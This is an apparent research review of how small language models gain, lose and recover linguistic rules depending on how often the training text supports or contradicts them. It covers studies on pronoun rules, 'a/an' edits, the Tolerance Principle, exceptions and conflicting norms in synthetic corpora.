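Li and Sreedhar trained an 11.5-million-parameter model for 4,400 steps on filtered web text, with about 65,000 tokens per step. By step 925, it chose "she" over "he" after 94 percent of held-out openings such as "Sue cried because". From step 3,500 on, it almost never did, though it still chose "he" after "Tom cried because" every time. Nobody had removed evidence for the rule from the training text, and the overall loss did not reflect the change. In two more runs with different seeds, accuracy rose and fell in the same way. They call this *natural ungrokking*, after "grokking", in which a network begins to generalize long after memorizing its training examples.

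They explain whether the rule survives by its support frequency, or how often the training text contains examples of it. For the pronoun rule, they counted how often "she" was the first pronoun within 16 tokens after a girl's name. TinyStories contains 1.67 such cases per thousand tokens, while the web corpus had too few for their program to measure. They trained nine models on each corpus, using three amounts of data and three seeds for each amount. The rule survived in all nine TinyStories models and in none of the web models, although one web model ended at 77 percent, just short of the 80 percent required for survival. The amount of data affected only how far the rule fell. Four rules with more support, including the choice between "a" and "an", survived in the web models trained on the most data.

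This measure counts every occurrence of a rule, regardless of how many different words the rule applies to. Repetition alone can help. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) found that a small model became more accurate with more passes over the same data.

The pronoun test has only 12 held-out items, a small sample for such exact percentages. Li and Sreedhar therefore wrote 864 more with new sentence patterns, and the models kept or lost the rule in the same cases as before.

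### One pattern displaces another

The web model might have lost the connection between names and pronouns, or a stronger habit of writing "he" might have overridden it. The results for "Tom cried because" don't distinguish between these explanations, since the habit alone would produce the right answer there. In the two web runs where the margin of "she" over "he" after girls' names was large enough to track, it fell below zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and accuracy collapsed at steps 2,800 and 3,000. With the most training data, the final margin averaged +3.68 on TinyStories and −0.52 on web text. "She" is therefore typically about 40 times as probable as "he" in the TinyStories models, while "he" is about 1.7 times as probable as "she" in the web models.

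Li and Sreedhar call this *displacement*, meaning that a more frequent pattern takes over the cases in which it conflicts with the rule. The frequent pattern seems to do more than narrowly outweigh the rule at the output. The researchers tried to read the gender of the name from the activations at the point where the model predicts the pronoun. They succeeded 96 percent of the time in the TinyStories models but only 56 percent in the web models, which is not much better than guessing. The web models had apparently stopped carrying most of this information forward. However, the reading method was simple and could have missed a weak signal, and the researchers devised this analysis after they knew the main results.

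Other abilities can also fade during training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), models first solve a task using examples in the prompt and later rely mostly on information stored in their parameters. The paper finds that the two strategies can help each other develop even though they compete.

### What happens when researchers edit the evidence

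The edits within TinyStories are stronger evidence than the comparison between TinyStories and web text, because the two datasets differ in much besides support frequency. When Li and Sreedhar changed every "she" that supported the rule to "he", all three models lost the rule, and the average margin fell from +3.68 to −2.99. When they changed 43.7 percent of them, which left supporting and contrary examples about equally common, the average margin was +0.27. None of the three models had clearly lost the rule, but only one still met the standard for survival.

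The experiment on "a" and "an" gives a more detailed picture. The original corpus has 485,862 cases of "an" before a vowel and 20,731 of "a" before a vowel, a ratio of 23.4 to 1. Li and Sreedhar changed a growing share of the correct cases to "a" and left everything else alone. They trained three models on each version:

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Correct cases per incorrect case | Average final accuracy | Range over three runs |
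|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 | 0.96 | 0.95–0.98 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.55–0.76 |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.37–0.66 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13–0.47 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Average accuracy on unrelated rules stayed within 0.05 of its original level throughout. Nothing else in the corpus changed, so differences between corpora can't explain the decline. This is the best answer to the objection about TinyStories and web text.

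The experiment does not isolate the effect of how often a rule appears, because each edit both removes an example of the rule and adds a violation. After half of the cases had changed, the corpus still had about 243,000 correct uses of "an", far more than most rules need to have an effect on a small model, but it also had about 264,000 incorrect uses of "a". The experiment therefore shows that the balance between supporting and contrary evidence matters, but not that a corpus with fewer examples and no added violations would have the same effect. Li and Sreedhar cite studies in which models still learned a construction from related examples after researchers removed the direct ones.

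More examples of one form can also make a model less likely to use another, even when the text contains no errors. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), fine-tuning a model on more examples of a conventional wording made it avoid the unconventional alternative more strongly.

### Attempts to restore the rule

If a lack of support makes the web models lose the pronoun rule, adding support should prevent the loss. Li and Sreedhar added documents in which "she" followed girls' names and "he" followed boys' names, and removed an equal amount of other text. They tried four doses, from a hundredth of the support frequency in TinyStories to three times that frequency. None of the 12 models recovered the rule. One scored 92 percent on girls' names but failed the control with boys' names, apparently because it had begun to favour "she" everywhere. The average margin rose to +0.16 at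 the dose that matched TinyStories, but fell back to −0.28 at three times that dose.

The examples might have come too late, since about a third of them arrived after the point where the rule usually collapsed. The researchers repeated the experiment with the whole matching dose in the first 2,400 steps. One model reached 100 percent while the extra examples lasted, then fell back to 66 percent. The others ended at 17 and 36 percent. Putting the examples after step 2,800 did not work either.

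Li and Sreedhar conclude that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore, but their two interventions used different names. The destructive edit changed the pronouns after names that appear in the test. The added documents used other names so that a model could not pass the test by memorization, which meant it had to extend the rule from one group of names to another. Adding new sentences about the tested names would show how much of the asymmetry comes from this difference. The experiment is good evidence that a large number of examples doesn't guarantee a general rule, and weaker evidence that a lost rule can't be recovered.

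### Predictions that failed

Li and Sreedhar recorded 42 predictions before they looked at the relevant results. Of these, 22 were correct and 12 were wrong. The researchers could not score the other eight because a control or a measuring instrument had failed. One wrong prediction was that the "a/an" rule would survive when correct and incorrect cases were about equally common, but no model reached the required 80 percent.

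A more important failure was that the theory mispredicted which rules would have the least support. The researchers expected a rule to survive if its supporting examples outnumbered those of its competitor by enough, so they predicted that the gender rules would have the lowest ratios in the web corpus. The "a/an" rule and a negation rule had lower ratios, and both survived. The prediction failed partly because the counting program recognized only single-token names and missed the girls' names in the web corpus entirely. A simpler count of neighbouring words gives the two gender rules ratios of 0.46 and 0.50, and all the other rules ratios above 1. This fits the theory, but the researchers made that count after seeing which rules had collapsed. They have set aside 18 trained models, which nobody has examined yet, for a proper test. Until that test is done, support frequency helps to explain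 why some rules survive, but nobody can use it to calculate exactly how many examples a rule needs.

### Why larger models keep rarer rules

The necessary frequency almost certainly depends on the size of the model. Li and Sreedhar ran their pronoun test on Pythia, a family of public models with saved copies from throughout training. The rule appeared early in all five sizes they tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It then collapsed in the models with fewer than 410 million parameters, most severely in the smallest. They had predicted this order, but their prediction of how far the 70-million-parameter model would fall was slightly off. They did not edit any Pythia model's training data, so the cause of these collapses is only inferred from the small experiments.

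Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They first studied a simple network that learns several tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features, the pieces of information it extracts from its input. A feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. After enough training, the network keeps the most useful features that fit.

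Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and a rare one 5 percent, and that in each task the successive features have values of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The first feature of the rare task has a usefulness of only 0.05. A network with room for four features will use all of them on the common task, although it could easily learn the rare task if trained on that task alone. With room for a fifth, it begins to learn the rare task, because the common task's fifth feature has a usefulness of only 0.04.

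The same competition affects what a network retains from one example to the next. In a small network, a rare example changes some parameters, but updates from common tasks undo the change before another rare example arrives. A larger network has nearly solved the common tasks, so their updates are weak and the changes from rare examples can add up.

To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues invented a ranking of 100 arbitrary words. Each example had two of these words and a third word that indicated whether the first ranked below the second, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" means yes. They inserted the examples into ordinary text at rates from about a thousand per batch (the text used for one update) to one every ten batches, and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They held out half of the word pairs for testing. Only the larger models learned the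 ranking from rare examples well enough to judge new pairs. In another experiment, they kept the total number of examples the same but inserted them in clusters, up to 100 at once every 100 batches. Short gaps between clusters made almost no difference, but longer ones raised the loss on the task.

This experiment fills part of the gap that the "a/an" edits leave, because it varies how often a rule appears without adding violations. It is also closer to the arbitrary norms of the profile language than a rule of English grammar. It fits the Pythia results but doesn't explain why Li and Sreedhar's added examples failed. Huang and colleagues did not test frontier-sized models or very long training, and they present their account as one of several reasons why larger models learn more.

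Longer training cannot always make up for a low frequency. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and web text, then tested whether the models could recall details such as a person's birth city. When biographies made up 20 percent of the text, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after it had seen each one about 3,000 times. When they made up more than 30 percent, it began to remember them after far less training. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity has to use it where it will reduce the loss most, and that below a certain frequency, learning ordinary web text reduces the loss more than learning the biographies.

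Removing some biographies while keeping their total share of the text the same makes each remaining one more frequent, and models then remembered more of them. In another experiment, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the frequency needed to remember a biography by a factor of about 14. Unlike a rule, which can cover many cases, facts about individual people have to be memorized one by one. But Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for calculating the slope of a line, which is closer to learning a rule.

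### When the shortcut comes first

A model can also learn a frequent pattern first and later replace it with a rule. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text and on sentences that compared two countries by area. At regular intervals, they used three facts to predict each model's choices: which country the training text had mentioned more often, which came first in the question, and which was larger. They left out one fact at a time to estimate how much the model's behaviour depended on it.

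When comparisons made up 0.1 percent of the text, the models at first tended to choose the country they had seen more often, a reasonable shortcut because larger countries are also mentioned more. They then tended to choose by position in the question. The correct answer began to affect their choices only after about 2,500 steps. With 0.01 percent or no comparisons, the models never stopped choosing by position; with 1 percent, they skipped that stage. In a separate run with 1 percent, Chan and colleagues held out a fifth of the country pairs. The model did about as well on these as on the pairs it had trained on, so it had not simply memorized the answers.

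Making all countries about equally frequent weakened the initial shortcut and helped the models learn the correct procedure sooner. This required selecting different passages of natural text, which probably also changed the topics, so the change was less precise than replacing "an" with "a". Late in ordinary training, the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

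Chan and colleagues found the same order in OLMo-2, a family of public models trained on natural text without the researchers' added comparisons. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion version began to learn this after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. The researchers could not vary the data at this scale, so they have no direct evidence that frequency caused the delay.

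These results seem to contradict those for pronouns, where models eventually followed the common pattern. One likely reason is that the added comparisons were always correct and used the same wording as the test, so the training signal for the correct procedure was unusually consistent. Model size also matters. Both studies are consistent with the view that a model keeps a rule if it reduces the loss enough to justify the capacity it takes up, but neither establishes a threshold for other rules.

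### Do the results apply to norms?

Like many norms, the pronoun rule leads to the same behaviour as a simpler habit in most situations. If an assistant is meant to answer requests except under a rare condition, a model that lost the exception would still behave correctly in nearly every conversation, and its loss curve might look normal. Passing a test halfway through training would not guarantee that the finished model still followed the norm, so it would be sensible to run conflict probes at several points in training.

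The exact frequencies are much less likely to carry over. TinyStories demonstrates the pronoun rule but presumably never explains it, whereas people often state norms, give reasons for them and criticize those who break them. A count of demonstrations would leave out these statements, reasons and criticisms. None of these experiments varied how often the text stated a rule in words, so they don't show whether one clear statement could teach a rule as well as many examples.

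Training text may also contradict norms more often than it contradicts grammar rules. Before any edits, TinyStories had more than 23 correct uses of "an" for each incorrect "a", and few norms of conduct are followed that consistently in web text. When correct and incorrect uses were about equally common, accuracy fell to 67 percent despite hundreds of thousands of correct examples. For a norm that people often break, the number of violations in the text could therefore matter at least as much as the number of times someone follows it.

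## How exceptions affect the learning of a rule

Most rules in natural text have *exceptions*, cases that meet the rule's condition but do not follow it. Most English verbs, for example, take *-ed* in the past tense, but "go", "take" and over a hundred others have their own forms. A child may say "went" at first, then switch to "goed", and later return to "went". Psychologists call this *U-shaped learning* because accuracy on irregular verbs falls before it recovers.

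U-shaped learning was central to the past-tense debate, which began in 1986 when Rumelhart and McClelland presented a neural network that learned past tenses without any explicit rules. Pinker and Prince published a critique two years later. Belth, Payne and colleagues (2021), in *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity*, describe how the debate revived in 2018, when Kirov and Cotterell reported better accuracy with a modern network. Later studies challenged that result by comparing such networks with people on invented words. Belth and colleagues also note that children wrongly add *-ed* in about 8 to 10 percent of their past-tense forms but extend an irregular pattern, as in "bite, bote", only about 0.2 percent of the time. Children seem to treat *-ed* as a rule and the irregular forms as facts about particular verbs.

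For someone designing a synthetic corpus, the practical question is how many exceptions a rule can have before a learner stops generalizing it.

### The Tolerance Principle

The linguist Charles Yang, in *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, gives an exact answer. Suppose a rule applies to *N* different items, such as verbs, and *e* of them are exceptions. Learners extend the rule to new items if

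e ≤ N / ln N

and otherwise memorize the items that follow it. Both numbers count types, so "went" is one exception no matter how often a child hears it. The principle also leaves no room for half-learned rules. A rule with one exception too many should fail completely.

Yang derives the limit from the time it takes to find a word's form. Yang assumes that a speaker first goes through a list of exceptions, from the most common to the rarest, and applies the rule only if the word is not on the list. Yang cites reaction-time studies in which people process irregular words faster than regular ones, as they would if they searched in this order. A speaker without a rule would instead keep all *N* items in one list.

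Finding the *i*-th item on a list takes *i* steps. Yang also assumes Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The *i*-th of *N* words then has a probability of 1/(*i* × H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Multiplying this by *i* steps gives 1/H_N for every word, so the average search through the full list takes

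T(list) = N / H_N

steps. If the speaker has a rule, the exceptions make up *e*/*N* of the words and take *e*/H_e steps on average. Every other word takes *e* steps, because the speaker has to go through all the exceptions before applying the rule:

T(rule) = (e/N) × (e/H_e) + (1 − e/N) × e

The learner adopts the rule if this time is the shorter of the two. For large *N*, H_N is close to ln *N*, and the two times are about equal when *e* = *N*/ln *N*.

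| Types the rule applies to | Most exceptions allowed (N/ln N) | Share of types |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.77 | 36% |
| 100 | 21.7 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 144.8 | 14% |

A rule can therefore tolerate proportionally more exceptions in a small vocabulary than in a large one. In a collection of speech to children that Yang analysed, 1,022 verbs occur in the past tense and 127 of them are irregular. The limit for that many verbs is 147 exceptions, so children can still learn *-ed* as a rule.

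Other rules should appear and then disappear as the learner's vocabulary grows. English allows "I gave them a book" but not "I said them no". Among the 40 most common verbs of this type, 10 do not allow the construction, which is just within the limit of 10.8. Among the 50 most common, 16 do not allow it, which exceeds the limit of 12.8. A child who knows few verbs should therefore adopt the rule and say things like "I delivered you pizzas", then abandon it after learning more verbs, even though most of them still follow it.

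The limit *N*/ln *N* is strictly an approximation for large *N*, as Alves (2022) notes in *Deriving Dynamical Systems for Language Based on the Tolerance Principle*. With 16 types and six exceptions, the original expressions give 4.67 steps for the rule and 4.73 for the full list. The rule is slightly faster, so learners should tolerate six exceptions, but the approximation allows only five. With 100 types, the original expressions allow 23 exceptions and the approximation allows 21. Yang writes that the approximation fits the evidence, for reasons nobody understands.

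### Tests on infants and children

This difference matters for the most direct test of the principle, Shi and Emond's *The threshold of rule productivity in infants* (2023). In the study, 48 infants aged 14 months heard three-word sentences in Russian, which none of them was learning. In a rule-following example, they heard a sentence and then the same sentence with two words swapped. The swapped words were the first two for half of the infants and the last two for the other half. An exception was a sentence with no swapped version. One group heard 11 rule-following examples and 5 exceptions, and the other heard 10 and 6.

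The infants then heard new sentences with either the swap they knew or the other one. In earlier experiments of this kind, infants who had learned the rule looked longer at a screen when the pattern was unfamiliar. The first group looked 2.3 seconds longer on average. The second group's difference was 0.54 seconds, too small to distinguish from zero. Most examples followed the rule in both groups, so if any majority were enough, both should have learned it. Shi and Emond also compared their results with earlier experiments, in which 80 or 100 percent of the examples followed the rule. Infants in those experiments did no better than the ones who heard 11 examples and 5 exceptions, which suggests that learning changes suddenly at some point rather than gradually as exceptions become rarer.

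The statistical evidence that the two groups differ is modest. The p-value was 0.04, and the data were only about twice as likely if the first group had learned more than if the groups did not differ. The result also fits the approximation better than the original expressions behind it, which allow six exceptions. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate a well-known 1999 finding that infants learn simple syllable patterns such as "ga ti ti". They found no evidence of rule learning in data from 650 infants in 30 laboratories. Those infants were younger, at 5 to 12 months, and the rule was different, so the study does not refute Shi and Emond. But it is another reason to be cautious about a sharp threshold inferred from two groups of 24.

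Results with older learners are mixed. The principle fits the plural experiment by Schuler and colleagues, in which children tolerated four exceptions among nine nouns but not six, since its limit for nine nouns is 4.1. However, *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It* reports an artificial-language experiment in which participants' use of competing suffixes did not match the principle.

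### Tests on a small language model

In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi looked for the same threshold in BabyBERTa, a small transformer language model designed for the amount of language a child might hear. During training, a program hides 15 percent of the tokens in each sentence and the model predicts them from the rest. Friedman and colleagues trained many models from scratch, varying the number of sentences, the share of exceptions and the number of passes through the data.

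The first experiment resembled the one with infants. The vocabulary consisted of 10,000 random strings of letters, half for training and half for testing. Each sentence had three words followed by the same three in a different order. The words A B C were followed by B A C in sentences that followed the rule and by A C B in exceptions. For the test, the researchers wrote 1,000 pairs of sentences with new words. The correct sentence in each pair used B A C and the other used C A B, an order that never occurred in training.

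With four passes through the data, models learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, even without exceptions. With ten passes, they showed some learning with 2,000. Accuracy was about the same after ten passes through 4,000 sentences as after four passes through 10,000, both of which total 40,000 sentences read. The infants had needed 11 different examples, each repeated four times.

Many models also scored well with more exceptions than the principle allows. To see whether the threshold still had some effect, the researchers fitted one straight line to the accuracies below it and another to those above it, and tested for a jump between the two. They did this for six combinations of corpus size and number of passes, and none showed a significant jump.

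The second experiment used a much simpler rule: a string of 16 binary digits should start with 1. Exceptions started with 0, and the other digits were random. In the test, the model compared two strings that differed only in the first digit. It learned the rule from as few as 400 strings with four passes over the data, and from as few as 200 with ten. Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, again with no significant drop at the threshold.

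The first experiment is a weak test of how exceptions affect a rule. The exceptions were chosen arbitrarily, but they all followed a second regular pattern that the model could learn. In both patterns, two neighbouring words change places and the third stays put. In C A B, every word moves, so a model that had learned only that neighbours swap would prefer B A C to C A B, even if it had no preference for the main rule over the exceptions. This makes the high accuracy above the threshold much less surprising. The infants' test also used an unfamiliar order, but their exceptions included no competing way to rearrange a sentence.

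The binary experiment avoids this problem by comparing the majority pattern directly with the exceptions, but the gradual decline is still hard to interpret. As with the name rule, a model that only copied the training frequencies would pass every pair as long as exceptions made up less than half of the data. The decline probably reflects imperfect learning from a few hundred strings. As the majority gets weaker, irrelevant differences in the other 15 digits can change the result of the comparison more often.

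Yang could also reply that the principle assumes learners encounter items often enough to memorize them, so a model that needs ten passes to learn anything does not contradict it. Yang suggests that children probably apply the principle to a few hundred items at most, which would exclude the larger corpora in the first experiment but not the binary strings.

A transformer performs the same sequence of computations for a given input however many exceptions there are. Yang's argument depends on the time it takes to search a list of exceptions, so it gives no reason to expect the threshold in such a model. The threshold's absence is therefore little evidence about children, but it does mean that researchers who build corpora can't safely use *N*/ln *N* to estimate how many violations a corpus can contain before a model fails to learn a norm. The experiment on "a" and "an" also found a gradual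 decline when violations replaced correct examples.

### Learning the rule and remembering the exceptions

A learner ideally does two things at once: it applies the rule to new cases and remembers the exceptions it has met. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out mathematically when this is possible. In their model, each training example is a list *x* of *d* random numbers with a label *y*, which is either +1 or −1:

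y = sign(w · x / √d) with probability 1 − ε

y = +1 or −1 at random with probability ε

Here *w* is a hidden list of weights that defines the rule, and ε is the proportion of examples that are "facts", whose labels have nothing to do with the rule. Half of the facts agree with the rule by chance, so only a proportion ε/2 of the labels contradict it. The learner does not know which examples are facts, and during training they look exactly like errors in the data. Facts differ from errors in the test, which checks whether the learner remembers the random labels as well as whether it can apply the rule to new examples.

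A simple linear classifier can't do both well, because weights that capture the rule are no help with random labels. A model with many more parameters can. Farné and colleagues analyse *kernel methods*, which behave like very wide networks whose internal features stay fixed during training. In this setting, the best balance depends on only two numbers. One, μ₁, measures the strength of the linear part of the model, which captures the rule. The other, μ⋆, measures the non-linear part, which stores individual examples. For a model trained to minimize squared error, the best ratio is

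μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This comes to 1.03 when 10 percent of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are. A model needs more room to memorize more facts. At the best ratio, the model memorizes every training label and still applies the rule as well as any model of this type can.

The theory has no tolerance limit. When there are many examples, the error rate on new ones is approximately

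error ≈ C(ε) / √(n/d), where C(ε) = √(π − 2(1 − ε)²) / (√2 π (1 − ε))

and *n* is the number of training examples. With 100 examples for each of the *d* input numbers, the model makes 3.1 percent errors if a tenth of the labels are random and 7.3 percent if half are. To get down to 3.1 percent in the second case, it would need between five and six times as much data. Exceptions make the rule more expensive to learn, but the error still approaches zero unless every label is random.

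The Tolerance Principle and the Rules-and-Facts model give different predictions about the effect of a larger corpus. Under the Tolerance Principle, a rule with 20 percent exceptions survives with 100 types but fails with 1,000. In the Rules-and-Facts model, more examples always help in the long run. The results from BabyBERTa look more like the second prediction. However, the exceptions in the Rules-and-Facts model have random labels, so their effects on the learned rule tend to cancel out. Exceptions in real corpora may all follow a competing pattern, in which case their effects would not cancel out.

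Farné and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs, using consistent labels for cats and dogs and random labels for cars. Kernel methods showed a similar trade-off between learning the rule and learning the facts, and deeper networks that learned their own features reduced it substantially. Since all the random labels belonged to cars, a network could learn to recognize where the rule did not apply. That would be harder if the exceptions looked like every other case.

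A single exception to a rule can cause a model to make mistakes in cases the exception doesn't cover. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) considers a ranking of nine items, which could be sports teams. A model learns that team 1 beats team 2, team 2 beats team 3, and so on down to team 9. It also learns one exception, that team 6 beats team 4. The researchers then test the model on pairs absent from training, such as teams 3 and 7, where the ranking implies that team 3 wins.

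In their theory, the model gives each team a score *r* and separately remembers the pairs it has seen. For teams *j* and *k*, its prediction is

new pair: r_j − r_k

training pair: m × y + (1 − m) × (r_j − r_k)

where *y* is +1 if team *j* won in training and −1 if it lost, and *m*, between 0 and 1, shows how far the model relies on memory. Memory can store the exception, but the exception also distorts the scores. Teams 4, 5 and 6 now beat one another in a circle, and their scores tend to run in the wrong order. This pulls down the scores of the teams above them and pushes up those of the teams below. If the effect is strong enough, the model predicts that team 7 beats team 3, although nothing in its training data suggests this. Without an exception, the theory predicts no such errors as long as the model's features represent the teams at least partly separately.

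Cheng and Lippl found similar errors when they fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on made-up match results and poker hands. The models were usually right about new pairs on the same side of the circle. On pairs from opposite sides, some did well and others did worse than chance. In one experiment, they trained only the final layer of a model and penalized changes to its parameters. As they increased the penalty, the model's answers about teams 3 and 7 became systematically wrong. This may matter in practice because developers often limit parameter changes during fine-tuning to preserve what a model already knows. However, rankings are unusual rules because every comparison depends on the same set of scores.

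### Exceptions learned, lost and recovered

A neural network can show U-shaped learning without any change in its training data. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, trained a small network to return the height of a sine wave at any point between 0 and 1, except that between 0.55 and 0.70 the correct answer was 0.8 higher. About 15 percent of the examples fell in this range. Averaged over 20 runs, the network first learned about 0.65 of the extra 0.8. This fell to 0.43, even as the network got better at the rest of the curve, and then rose towards the correct value.

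The temporary loss was larger when the exceptions were rarer. When they made up 2.5 percent of the examples, the network lost about 0.5 of the extra height after its early progress. At 40 percent, it lost almost nothing. Two of three other main curves produced the same pattern, but the third produced practically no loss, and Sabatelli leaves open which property of a problem is responsible. The network later relearned the exceptions, so a test halfway through training would have underestimated what it eventually learned. In the web corpus, by contrast, a more common pattern permanently displaced the pronoun rule.

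Belth and colleagues explain U-shaped learning differently. Their program searches for rules that satisfy the Tolerance Principle as its vocabulary grows. In simulations of 100 children, it consistently learned *-ed* by about 500 words. It then made mistakes on irregular verbs it had already met, and later corrected them. On their account, accuracy on irregular verbs declines because new words bring the number of exceptions below the rule's limit. Sabatelli's network had the equivalent of a fixed vocabulary. Both effects could occur in a child, so the shape of the curve alone can't show which explanation is right.

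People also tend to learn the rule before its exceptions. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people sorted eight drawings of bugs into two groups. A single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Among participants who saw all the bugs in a mixed order, accuracy on the exceptions was 44 percent in the first part of training, which is worse than guessing, evidently because many applied the rule to them. By the final test, 44 percent of these participants followed the rule and its exceptions, while 30 percent still followed the rule alone.

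The researchers trained a small network on each participant's exact sequence of bugs. For the mixed order, 41 percent of the networks learned the rule with its exceptions and 40 percent learned only the rule. The networks' similarity to people is somewhat less impressive because the researchers had chosen the networks' settings to match people's average accuracy, but it does show that a general learning procedure can produce the human pattern without a separate mechanism for rules.

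In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found a similar order in small transformers trained on artificial grammars without exceptions. At first, the models improved equally on training sentences and new ones. Much later, the larger models memorized the training sentences and got worse at new ones. This suggests that a model would learn exceptions late if it could only memorize them. Sabatelli's network made early progress on its exceptions, but those all lay in one range, so it did not have to memorize them individually.

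### Arbitrary and conditional exceptions

A model has to memorize an *arbitrary exception*, because nothing else about the case indicates that the rule does not apply. A *conditional exception* follows from a further condition, often introduced by "unless", so it is itself a narrower rule. In the profile language's prioritized rules, for example, Bob is a builder unless he keeps a parrot.

Under the Tolerance Principle, exceptions that share a distinguishing feature affect learning differently from exceptions that don't. Suppose a corpus describes 100 Bobs with different surnames, of whom 75 are builders and 25 are bakers. The principle allows at most 21.7 exceptions among 100 cases, so the learner should not acquire the rule that Bobs are builders. But if the 25 bakers are exactly the Bobs who keep lizards, the learner can divide the group and acquire two rules without exceptions, that Bobs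 with lizards are bakers and that Bobs without lizards are builders. If the bakers are spread across all kinds of pet owners, the learner can't divide the group this way.

When no rule covers enough words, the program built by Belth and colleagues divides the vocabulary by some feature and searches each part again. German plurals require this because none of their five main endings covers enough nouns for the rest to be treated as exceptions. After dividing the nouns by gender and final sounds, the program can find endings that are regular within a group.

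Moral exceptions mostly resemble the conditional kind. People who think they should keep their promises usually accept that they may break one to help someone in an emergency. They can apply this exception to an emergency they have never come across, which they couldn't do if they had only memorized a list of excusable cases. Some social rules have arbitrary exceptions, as when a club exempts one family from its dress code, but these seem less typical of morality.

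The comparison has limits. A single word can show that someone keeps a lizard, but no list of words defines an emergency. Moral exceptions can also conflict with each other. Ordinary text also contains many promises that people break because they are lazy or forgetful. Both these violations and justified exceptions make kept promises less frequent in the corpus. To tell them apart, a model has to use the surrounding text, such as a description of the emergency or of the other person's anger.

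The experiments above offer only indirect evidence about whether arbitrary exceptions or exceptions that depend on a condition interfere more with learning a rule. The random labels in the Rules-and-Facts model are arbitrary, while Sabatelli's exceptions depend on a condition, but the two projects differ in almost everything else. In the bug experiment, a combination of features determined the exceptions, but all eight bugs appeared in training, so a participant who had memorized two of them would have scored as well as one who had learned the condition. Krestnikov's comparison of random errors with a consistent false rule is more direct, but the correct and false rules applied to the same problems, and no condition indicated which one to use.

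The two corpora about Bobs would allow a direct test. They contain the same number of builders, bakers and lizards, but only in the first do the lizards belong to the bakers. The researcher could train a model on each corpus, then ask it about Bobs with new surnames and no lizard. Under the Tolerance Principle, a learner should reliably call them builders after the first corpus and form no general rule after the second. A model that only copied frequencies would call them builders nearly every time after the first corpus and about 75 percent of the time after the second. Asking the model trained on the first corpus about new Bobs with lizards would show whether it had learned that Bobs with lizards are bakers or had just memorized the 25 bakers' surnames.

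## What models learn from a corpus with conflicting norms

If half of the Bobs in a corpus are builders and the other half are bakers, neither job is an exception. The corpus contains *conflicting norms*, two rules that require different behaviour in the same situation. A corpus can also contain a single norm that people break in many unrelated ways, or different norms followed by different people. Three versions of the profile corpus illustrate these cases. Half of the Bobs are builders in each version, and every profile in the last one begins with the name of its writer, Mira or Tomas.

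| Corpus | Jobs of the Bobs | Prediction of a model that copies frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Random violations | half builders, the rest spread over ten other jobs | builder 0.5, each other job 0.05 |
| Rival rules | half builders, half bakers | builder 0.5, baker 0.5 |
| Norms by speaker | builders if Mira writes, bakers if Tomas writes | builder 1 after Mira's name, baker 1 after Tomas's |

Even a model with no preference for any rule would behave differently after training on each corpus. Suppose it always writes its most probable word. After training on the corpus with random violations, it would call every Bob a builder. With rival rules, its choice would depend on tiny accidental differences in the corpus. With norms that vary by speaker, its choice would depend on the speaker, and the frequencies would not determine what to write for a new speaker.

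### Random errors and a consistent false rule

Krestnikov's experiments on mathematical problems compare random violations with rival rules. The main corpus pairs a correct and a wrong solution for each of 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In the version with random errors, one step of the wrong solution contains a random error, so it might end in 2x + 11. In the version with a consistent false rule, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type contain the same mistake. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the wrong solution here ends in 2x + 5.

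Copying the training frequencies would give a summed share of 50 percent throughout:

| Model size (parameters) | Share of correct solution, random errors | Share of correct solution, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

In small models, the summed share is too low for the correct solution, so the low figures for random errors don't mean that these models prefer mistakes. The figures for the false rule are slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions are a little shorter on average. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest model gave the correct one 49.3 percent.

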